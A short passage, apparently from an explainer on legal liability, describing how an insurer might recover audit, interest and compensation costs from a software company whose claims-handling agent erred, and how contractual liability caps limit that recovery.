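The insurer may then try to recover its costs from the software company. It can't use the product liability directive for its own losses, because it isn't an individual, so it has to rely on its contract with the company. It can't easily reclaim the 4,000 euros, which it owed the claimant from the start. Its losses are the cost of the audit, any interest and any compensation it paid for the illness. If the contract limits the software company's liability to, say, one year's fees, the insurer may have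 to bear much of these losses itself, even if the agent ignores dates.
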